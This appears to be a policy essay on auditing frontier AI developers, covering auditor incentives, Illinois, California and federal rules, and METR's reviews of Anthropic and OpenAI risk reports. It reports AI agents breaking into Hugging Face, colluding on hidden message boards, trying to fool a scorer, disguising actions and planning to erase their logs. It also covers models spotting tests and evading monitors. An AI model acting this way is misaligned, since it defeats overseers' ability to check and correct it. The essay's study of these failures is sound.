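Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. That could prevent the vaguest frameworks. But the bill's compliance auditor compares a developer's conduct with its framework and doesn't have to check the framework against the federal minimum. For developers below the top tier, which have no IVO, the government would probably have to make that check itself.

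A developer can also relax its framework later. Anthropic did so in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 24, 2026, which omits its earlier pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its old pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also wrote that tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that a company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. It committed instead to publishing risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

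The argument about competitors has some force when rivals are close behind. But any developer could use it to abandon almost any burdensome promise, and a compliance auditor would not have to decide whether it was sound. If Anthropic made the same change after the Illinois framework rules took effect, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would check that both had been published, then measure the company against the weaker policy. A pass would look the same as one earned under the stronger policy.

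An adequacy assessor couldn't avoid the question, because it would have to judge whether the company's measures were still sufficient without the pledge.

### The case for checking compliance anyway

A good defence of compliance audits is that they can expose broken promises. Outsiders can read a framework and judge whether its promises are strong, but they usually can't see whether the company kept them. A developer might promise to finish testing a model for biological-weapons risks before its employees use it widely, then miss the deadline without anyone outside knowing. An auditor with access to internal records could discover this without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

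A finding that a developer followed its framework is therefore good evidence about its conduct if the framework makes specific promises, but very weak evidence if the framework is vague. Anthropic's policy is detailed enough that it may be a useful standard even without the pause pledge. Readers could distinguish between developers to some extent by comparing both the frameworks and the compliance reports, but not from the verdicts alone.

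Compliance is also easier to check than adequacy. King compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether it is complete and on topic, and an adequacy assessment to laboriously judging the essay's argument. He understates how hard compliance can be to check, especially if the auditor has to find out who really made a release decision. Still, an auditor can usually document that a company skipped a promised test, whereas there is no accepted method for deciding whether the company's remaining risk is low enough.

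Adequacy assessments are still worth doing without a standard, though the lack of one is a reason to be cautious about their verdicts. An assessor could report that a safeguard failed in testing, or that a company had no plan for a particular threat, without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe. Regulators could also turn findings that recur across developers into minimum requirements, which later compliance audits could check.

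### The record of internal-control reports

Accounting offers some evidence on how well outsiders judge internal controls. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires managers of public companies to assess their company's controls over financial reporting. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the accounts, the company has a "material weakness" and must disclose it.

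When a company restates its accounts, that is, corrects figures it has already published, researchers can check whether it had warned investors about its controls while the figures were wrong. Rice and Weber (2012) did this in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, using companies whose errors had underlying control weaknesses. Only about a third had reported those weaknesses at the time, and the share fell over the years studied. Reporting was less likely at larger companies, at those that needed outside capital, and at those that paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. It was more likely where auditors put in more effort.

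If auditors of AI developers did equally badly, about 67% of developers with weak controls would get a clean report. Suppose 98% of those with sound controls also got one. The likelihood ratio of a clean report would then be about 1.5, which is better than the lenient auditor's 1.1 but far below the strict auditor's 3.2. A clean report would lower the chance that a developer has weak controls from 40% to 31%.

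The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often auditors and managers miss or conceal weaknesses, because the study covers only companies that later had to restate their accounts. It leaves out companies that reported a weakness early and fixed it before it caused a serious error. A weakness may also be easier to recognize after an error has come to light.

Bad reports seem to deserve more attention than clean ones, as with the lenient auditor in the earlier example. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) found that companies with reported material weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud revealed later.

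Companies may have good reason to keep quiet about weak controls. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found no sign that companies that restated their accounts were punished more if they had failed to report their weaknesses. Companies that had reported them were more likely to be sued and to have their managers and auditors replaced. One plausible explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim that they didn't know about it. An AI developer that discloses weak controls before an accident could face the same problem in court.

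An AI auditor would probably have a harder job than a financial auditor. Financial controls have a fairly clear purpose, to keep material errors out of the accounts, and auditors have decades of experience with them. DLA Piper reads the Illinois rule on internal controls as meaning controls over how the developer carries out its framework. On that reading, a developer could have excellent controls even if its framework were weak.

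Researchers would also find it hard to repeat Rice and Weber's study for AI. Safety incidents could replace restatements in such a study if outsiders could check what auditors had written about the same developer beforehand. Under the Illinois act, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the state's annual report will contain only anonymized, aggregated information, and the state's freedom of information law will not cover the individual reports. Unless an incident becomes public in some other way, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the developer involved had just received a clean audit.

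## What an auditor can find out about a developer

An auditor who sees only public documents can't do much better than the reviewers who graded developers for the Future of Life Institute. To check a developer's claims, an auditor needs access to evidence that the developer controls. The fullest record of what outsiders find with that kind of access comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have each let METR staff work inside the company.

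### Which false claims each kind of evidence can expose

| Evidence | A false claim it could expose | A false claim it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A risk report that contradicts the company's own system card | A summary that misstates unpublished results |
| Access to the model | "The model can't do this" | "This safeguard covers everyone who uses the model" |
| Internal test results | "Our tests found no warning signs" | "We ran no other tests" |
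| Training and security records | "We never rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning" | Any claim about events that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | "The safety team approved this release" | A claim that staff sincerely but wrongly believe |
| Permanent presence | "We follow this procedure every time" | A claim about work that the company keeps from the evaluator |

Testing a model is a good way to check what it can do, but a poor way to check how the company runs it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, to April 2026. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk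 Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. An auditor who asked the public version for weapons advice would probably have found the filters working, and employees would have said in good faith that they were on. The auditor would have found the problem by checking logs of which chats the filters had screened.

An auditor with access to internal test results can compare a published summary with the data behind it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told the reviewers privately that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic also told them about flaws in a test of how well its model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried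 about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected faults.

Testing a finished model can't settle claims about how the company trained it. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, partly to look for bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it intends. Only training records can show to what extent training rewarded such reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic's August disclosures included a case of this, along with an instance in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that safeguards built into a model do nothing to stop someone from stealing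 its weights. An auditor who wants to know whether theft is possible has to check security records for who can access the weights.

Interviews can reveal problems that an auditor didn't know to ask about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerned a hacking attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, weeks before the period that OpenAI had opened to review.

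An auditor working inside the company can try to break a safeguard instead of asking whether it works. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that one of its researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Playing the part of a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An auditor reading a description of the monitors could easily have missed both the weakness and the reason it was less serious than it seemed.

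### How much the auditor takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and his coauthors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides, mainly about a particular system | Yes, as the peak of current practice | Baseline for all frontier AI |
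| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, with more confidential evidence and a wider look at company-level risks | Within reach | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across the company's systems and processes | No | Research and early trials |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor about something important | No | Research, with trials after those of AAL-3 |

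Brundage and his coauthors write that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet "technically and organizationally feasible". They want funders to pay for research to make both levels practical and affordable, and they want leading developers to take part in trials. Secrecy is part of the difficulty, because auditors would need to see model internals, training processes and governance records that rivals and spies also want. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having AI systems summarize it.

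An auditor can sometimes show that a record is false. Ruling out deception is probably harder, because the auditor has to show that the company didn't hide or alter any record that matters, while working mostly from copies the company supplied.

Publishing the level along with the verdict would still help readers interpret a pass, because they would have some idea of how easily the developer could have fooled the auditor. They wouldn't know from the level whether the auditor's tests measured the right thing.

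### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of the risk reports that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later require. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models at the time was "very low, but not fully negligible".

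METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic critique of it, sample test data, written answers and calls with employees. METR agreed with the report's conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. This is only weak evidence of discipline, because the documented fixes were mostly to Anthropic's argument, and improving the argument doesn't make the model safer.

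Anthropic kept some details from the public, including how it filters training data, and METR thought this reasonable. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, so outsiders had to trust METR's judgment of those answers.

In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, but these had little influence on their conclusions. Their main objections were that the model might have recognized some of the tests as tests, and that there was very little evidence of the limits of what it could do on its own. They said they were more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

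In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looked much more closely at one piece of that evidence, a survey of Anthropic employees. The review examined the company's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's own tests of this ability were no longer informative because models were scoring near the maximum. The company relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

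The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous answer couldn't show that the risk was very low. Five of the 16 at first chose other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anyone could read about those five answers in the system card, but METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and METR expected the company to correct this in a revised version. METR also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because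 the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Under an arrangement that METR hopes to end, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, but it allowed publication and redacted nothing. The review was unusually informative, because readers learned that the company's conclusion was probably right but that its stated reasons were inadequate.

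A pass/fail verdict can hide how carefully a developer assessed its model's risks. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, but in the two from 2026 it relied partly on the model's record in public use. A careless risk assessment of a harmless model could therefore get the same favourable verdict as a careful one. The quality of the assessment would matter once a company had a dangerous model, and a record of public use isn't available for models that a developer keeps to itself. Anthropic disclosed such a model in August, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release, according to The Next Web.

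The reviews also can't show whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals, because every review of a developer's risk report in METR's list of publications is about an Anthropic report. So outsiders know more about the faults in Anthropic's reasoning than about the faults in other developers' reasoning, which could make Anthropic look worse for having been more open.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to confidential information, and more editorial independence, than it had received in earlier engagements. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which they run without authorization, but could not make them very hard to shut down. This is a substantial finding about the industry, but it covers the four developers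 together, so it gives outsiders no reason to prefer one of them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents had acted on their own to steal solutions to the exercises. OpenAI then let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

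METR confirmed that the agents had carried out the attack without authorization, but it came to a different view of the motive. OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they had found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to generate the passing answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got those answers. METR concluded that the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

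This correction affects what OpenAI needs to fix. The agents already had answers, and were also researching how to edit or delete the records of their own behavior. A company that thought its agents were after answer keys might only guard the keys better, which would not have stopped that research.

The investigators got much better evidence after telling OpenAI that its first set of transcripts was incomplete. That set had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. To check how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

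The terms were still narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in depth with nine researchers. OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, leaving out earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised its own infrastructure. The review also excluded OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any confidential information, and it allowed thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. It also removed some context on how it had trained one of the models. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

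OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see the report beforehand or check its claims, so their involvement wasn't an endorsement of everything in it.

The investigation also shows how far current practice is from AAL-4. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redactions, but they couldn't confirm that there were none. They also had to consider deception by the agents. More than 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised as something else, though all the cases found were small and easy to spot. Because there was far too much material for three people to read, the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught them making errors and could not rule out that they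 had lied.

### What access cannot settle

Even an auditor with complete access may get misleading results if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In 2025 METR doubted that Anthropic could rule out simple, hidden reasoning by its models about whether they were being tested. Reading a model's written reasoning helps somewhat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) cites it as one reason for thinking that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But by March 2026 METR expected models to be able to recognize some of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment.

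Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations it believes are real. Ten tests will catch it 99.9% of the time if it never recognizes a test, but only 22% of the time if it recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in those. In the other 78% of cases, the auditor would see the same clean results as it would from a safe model. More tests of the same kind help only if the model still fails to recognize some of them.

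Catastrophes are too rare to show whether an auditor's predictions were right. A model with a 1% chance per year of causing one would go eight weeks without a catastrophe 99.8% of the time, and a model with a 0.01% chance would do so 99.998% of the time. Eight weeks without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence about which chance is correct. METR's use of the public record was more reasonable than relying on the absence of a catastrophe, because METR was also looking for lesser incidents and for signs that the model was more capable than expected.

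Predictions are even harder to check when developers express risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Without numbers, even a long record of outcomes couldn't show whether either rating was right. In its March review, METR complained of a lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could perform. Such predictions would be a good place to start because an auditor could check them within weeks.

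An auditor could also use records of less serious incidents. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A developer could forecast how often its agents would evade their restrictions in the next three months, and an auditor could compare the forecast with the log. The comparison would show whether the developer understood its own systems, though it wouldn't establish the chance of a catastrophe.

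Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had stopped being informative because models did too well on them. A low score on such a test can show that a model lacks an ability, but an auditor can't tell from a top score how far the ability extends beyond the test.

Annual audits can also fall behind new releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. METR's review of the automated research claims ran from March 6 to May 8 and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered events to July 15. METR published its reviews of two sections on October 20 and November 5, by which time it had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

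Some findings go out of date more slowly. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behavior go out of date soonest, because models and the methods for getting around their safeguards keep changing. They also judge that findings about security and monitoring last longer, and that findings about who makes decisions last longest. A yearly audit could therefore be decent evidence about whether anyone has the power to stop a release, but poor evidence about whether the latest model is dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change. It also recommends fresh reviews after new releases and serious incidents, with automated checks in between.

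### Evaluators inside the companies

A permanent evaluator could keep up with new models better than one who visits once a year. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

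The public results so far are from shorter stays. On October 22, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. The exercise was much like the one at Anthropic that METR published in March, six months before the pledges. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR's proposal for developers to share evidence about their internal use of AI, lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026. By November 5, METR had published nothing from a permanent post at either company, though other evaluators may have arrangements of their own.

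An embedded evaluator would have had a better chance of noticing in the first few weeks that Anthropic's filters weren't running on contractors' chats, provided they could read the logs without having to know what to request. But an embedded evaluator who sees only what staff choose to show them may learn less than a visitor with broad access to records.

Embedded evaluators could also help outsiders compare developers. The two monitoring exercises don't allow such a comparison. Both found vulnerabilities, but METR tested only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and the number of vulnerabilities a skilled attacker finds in three weeks depends on where the attacker looks. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early essay by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, notes that outside auditors can see inside many developers, while a company's own auditors usually see only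 one. Evaluators with equal access to Anthropic and OpenAI could try the same attacks at both and publish how many each company's monitors caught.

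## Who chooses, pays and checks a private auditor

An evaluator might hesitate to publish a comparison of two developers if the one that came out worse could replace the evaluator. Developers will usually have that power. Under both the Illinois law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor.

### How a hired auditor becomes lenient

Nobody has to offer a bribe for this arrangement to produce reports that are too favourable. It can happen in ordinary steps:

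1. The developer talks to several auditors before it hires one, and learns roughly which of them will be demanding.
2. The auditor it hires finds something that could go either way, such as a skipped test that may or may not be a "material" deviation from the developer's framework.
3. A harsh judgment could cost the auditor next year's contract. A mild one costs it nothing at the time.
4. If the mild judgment is wrong, the mistake may come to light only years later, and other people will bear most of the harm.
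5. Auditors who give clients the benefit of the doubt keep them and attract more. Stricter auditors lose business until they relax or leave the market.

The last step can happen even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the strict and lenient auditors from the earlier example each start with 300 adequate developers and 200 inadequate ones, and any developer that fails moves to the other auditor. After one round, the lenient auditor has 632 clients and the strict one has 368. The lenient auditor has 80% of the inadequate developers, although neither auditor has changed its standards.

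A developer's choice of auditor can therefore be evidence about its safety. In this example, 51% of the lenient auditor's clients are inadequate after the first round, compared with 22% of the strict auditor's. Outsiders could use this evidence only if they knew which auditor was lenient. Even if they didn't, they could reasonably be suspicious of any developer that changed auditors after a bad report. US public companies already have to disclose a change of accounting firm, and a similar rule for AI developers would cost almost nothing.

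### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had these incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans into securities, then paid an agency to rate how safe the securities were. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the highest rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but certification didn't protect their ratings from this pressure. An agency that refused to give undeserved ratings would have lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

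In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang measured how far a leading credit rating agency's ratings departed from its own methods. They studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the income from a pool of debts into slices and pay investors in the safest slice first. The agency used a model to calculate how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, but it often gave that rating to a larger share. It tended to add more when the model supported a smaller share. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, a lower rating.

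The CDOs with the largest additions later suffered more severe downgrades than the others. If the analysts had overruled the model for a good reason, such as reassuring information it left out, those CDOs shouldn't have done worse. The study doesn't prove that fees caused the generous ratings, because the agency may have sincerely shared the optimism about housing at the time. Either way, investors who took the agency's definition of AAA at face value were using the wrong likelihood ratio.

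AI auditors have no accepted model to apply or overrule, so they will have to use far more judgment than rating agencies did. Regulators could at least require them to write down the result they expect from each test before running it, and to explain any conclusion more favourable than the results suggest.

### The Gujarat experiment

Griffin and Tang could only study a market in which the seller paid for the rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditor, and compared the results. The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Auditors measured pollutants in the plants' air emissions and wastewater and reported the readings to the state's pollution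 regulator. The regulator approved the auditors, but the plants normally chose and paid them.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
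- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, which was high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings at the same plants. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system to find out how accurate ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine solid particles in the air), when 59% did. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

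On these figures, even if every plant that failed was over the limit, the auditors passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. A pass was therefore at most about 1.14 times as likely for a clean plant as for a dirty one. That likelihood ratio makes it about as uninformative as a pass from the lenient auditor in the made-up example (1.1). The audits also couldn't sort plants by how much they polluted, because so many reported readings were clustered just under the limit.

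Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within a pollution limit. Auditors working under the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system. This is strong evidence that the false reports were due to the auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill or equipment.

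Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The reduction was modest, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings. So the reform reduced pollution somewhat as well as giving the regulator better information, and many audit reforms don't do both.

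The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the back-checks, because auditors could still have made up readings to save effort, no matter who paid them.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The strongest reason to apply the Gujarat results to AI is that AI auditors hired by developers will have the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors. The remedy is harder to copy. Back-checks depended on a second technician being able to sample the same chimney, which should give a similar reading, and IVOs have no such check on their estimates of catastrophic risk.

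A regulator could still recheck many of the facts behind an AI auditor's verdict. It could keep a frozen copy of the model and repeat a test of its hacking ability, or draw its own sample of logs to see whether safety filters had run. It could also arrange with the developer to plant a harmless fault, such as a gap in a copy of the logs, and see whether the auditor reported it. Paying auditors for accuracy on these items would be sensible, as long as the regulator didn't announce them in advance. Auditors who knew which items would be checked would neglect everything else.

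Better incentives also can't give auditors knowledge they lack. In Gujarat, methods for measuring pollution already existed, and auditors mainly needed a reason to use them honestly. An AI auditor with no stake in the result could still pass a dangerous model if the model recognized the tests and behaved well during them.

Rob Wiblin supports California's latest proposals, but acknowledges in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth. If there were three auditors and five developers, a random draw would often give a developer the same auditor two years running, and each auditor would know that it would soon audit the same few companies again.

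In such a small field, an auditor may depend on developers for more than fees. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to the nonprofit news organization CalMatters. METR had already acknowledged that concern about future invitations affected some of its decisions in the Hugging Face investigation. If a state assigned the audits, a developer couldn't take away that year's work, but it could still withhold early access to models, research partnerships and jobs. The state would therefore have to guarantee access as well as payment.

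The small number of developers would also make it hard to tell whether the reform was working. The researchers in Gujarat could detect a modest fall in pollution because they had hundreds of plants to compare, but nobody could run a convincing experiment on five developers.

Rotating auditors would help a little. If three auditors took turns examining the same five developers over three years, outsiders could see whether one auditor was more lenient than the others with every company. The comparison would be rough because the developers would change in that time, but it would still be better than having each developer stay with an auditor of its choice.

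### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, companies still pay for their own audits, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added inspections. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies and reviews a selection of their audits.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examined whether this oversight made investors trust companies' accounts more. A company's share price usually moves when it announces profits that differ from what investors expected, and a surprise of the same size should move the price further if investors trust the figures more. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their fiscal years ended, who audited them and when the PCAOB inspected that auditor. The study used these differences to separate the effect of oversight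 from other changes in the same period.

Gipper and colleagues found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news once PCAOB oversight had begun. Trading also increased more after companies filed their annual reports. This is good evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, but it doesn't by itself show that the accounts had become more accurate. Rice and Weber's study is a reason for caution, because companies failed to report most of the weaknesses it examined even though the PCAOB was already inspecting accounting firms.

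Inspections can also fail if auditors know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. KPMG staff had obtained stolen information about which of the firm's audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and had altered past audit work before the inspectors arrived. An AI regulator with only a few audits to choose from would have trouble keeping its choices unpredictable. It might do better to inspect every audit and vary what it checked.

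A simple calculation shows how much inspection it could take to keep a developer-paid auditor honest. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year in profit from each of five developers and expects to keep each one for five years. Each client is then worth $10 million to it, and its license is worth $50 million. Suppose it then finds that one client's safeguards are inadequate, and that failing this client would carry a 50% chance of losing its business, an expected loss of $5 million. An auditor that cared only about money would fail the client only if a false pass carried more than a 10% chance of losing its license.

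| How the regulator finds false passes | Chance that a false pass costs the license | What pays better |
|---|---|---|
| It waits for a catastrophe, with a 1% chance of one | 1% | Leniency |
| It rechecks one audit in five and catches half of the false passes | 10% | Neither |
| It rechecks every audit and catches half of the false passes | 50% | Honesty |
| It does the same, but revokes the license only one time in ten | 5% | Leniency |

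The regulator might well hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three organizations could do the work. But if the developer couldn't drop the auditor, the auditor would lose no money in this calculation by reporting that the developer had failed, and even a small chance of losing the license would make honesty more profitable. This is a good argument for combining assigned auditors with back-checks, as researchers did in Gujarat.

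### What the AI laws change

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main controls on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Approval by the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central pool | Back-checks, then pay for accuracy |
| US accounting | Company | Company | PCAOB inspections |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Limits on conflicts of interest |
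| FRONTIER Act, July text, for IVOs | Developer | Developer | Limits on conflicts of interest and a federal license |
| California laws of September 2026 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Registration, with optional designation as an IVO |
| California report of November 2026 | Possibly the state | Developer | State license |

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and from accepting pay that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but they leave the main incentive in place, because an auditor who owns no shares in the developer and charges a fixed fee still wants to be hired again next year. Rating agencies had a similar incentive even without a share in a bank's profits, because the bank could hire another agency.

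Lawmakers should also word any ban on result-dependent pay carefully. In the second year, auditors in Gujarat earned more for accurate readings, whether those readings were good or bad for the plant. A ban on rewarding auditors for a pass would still allow such accuracy bonuses, but a ban on all variable pay would not.

California's AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules. According to the legal news site Mondaq, an auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who in the previous 12 months had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee itself. Read literally, it could, but that would prevent almost any private audit.

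From January 1, 2029, auditors will need to register with California's Government Operations Agency before they offer audits of the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. Under *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, 2026, the agency must set up the registry by December 1, 2027. To register, an auditor mainly has to submit information about its business, certifications, services and procedures. Registration therefore identifies the auditor but provides very little evidence about whether its reports are accurate. In Gujarat, auditors approved by the regulator still passed most violators.

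The agency will be able to investigate violations of AB 1405, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general. Auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could check after an accident what the auditor had known. But Mondaq's summary of the law includes no requirement that the agency repeat a sample of audits when nothing appears to be wrong.

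SB 813 creates the higher tier. To become an IVO, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. It must then report every year on its methods, governance changes and any funding relevant to its independence. If the agency asks for enough detail, outsiders could learn from these reports how much of an IVO's income came from a single developer. The agency has until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria.

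Audits are voluntary under the law, so a developer in California can choose its auditor or choose not to be audited. The law may give audited developers an advantage in lawsuits.

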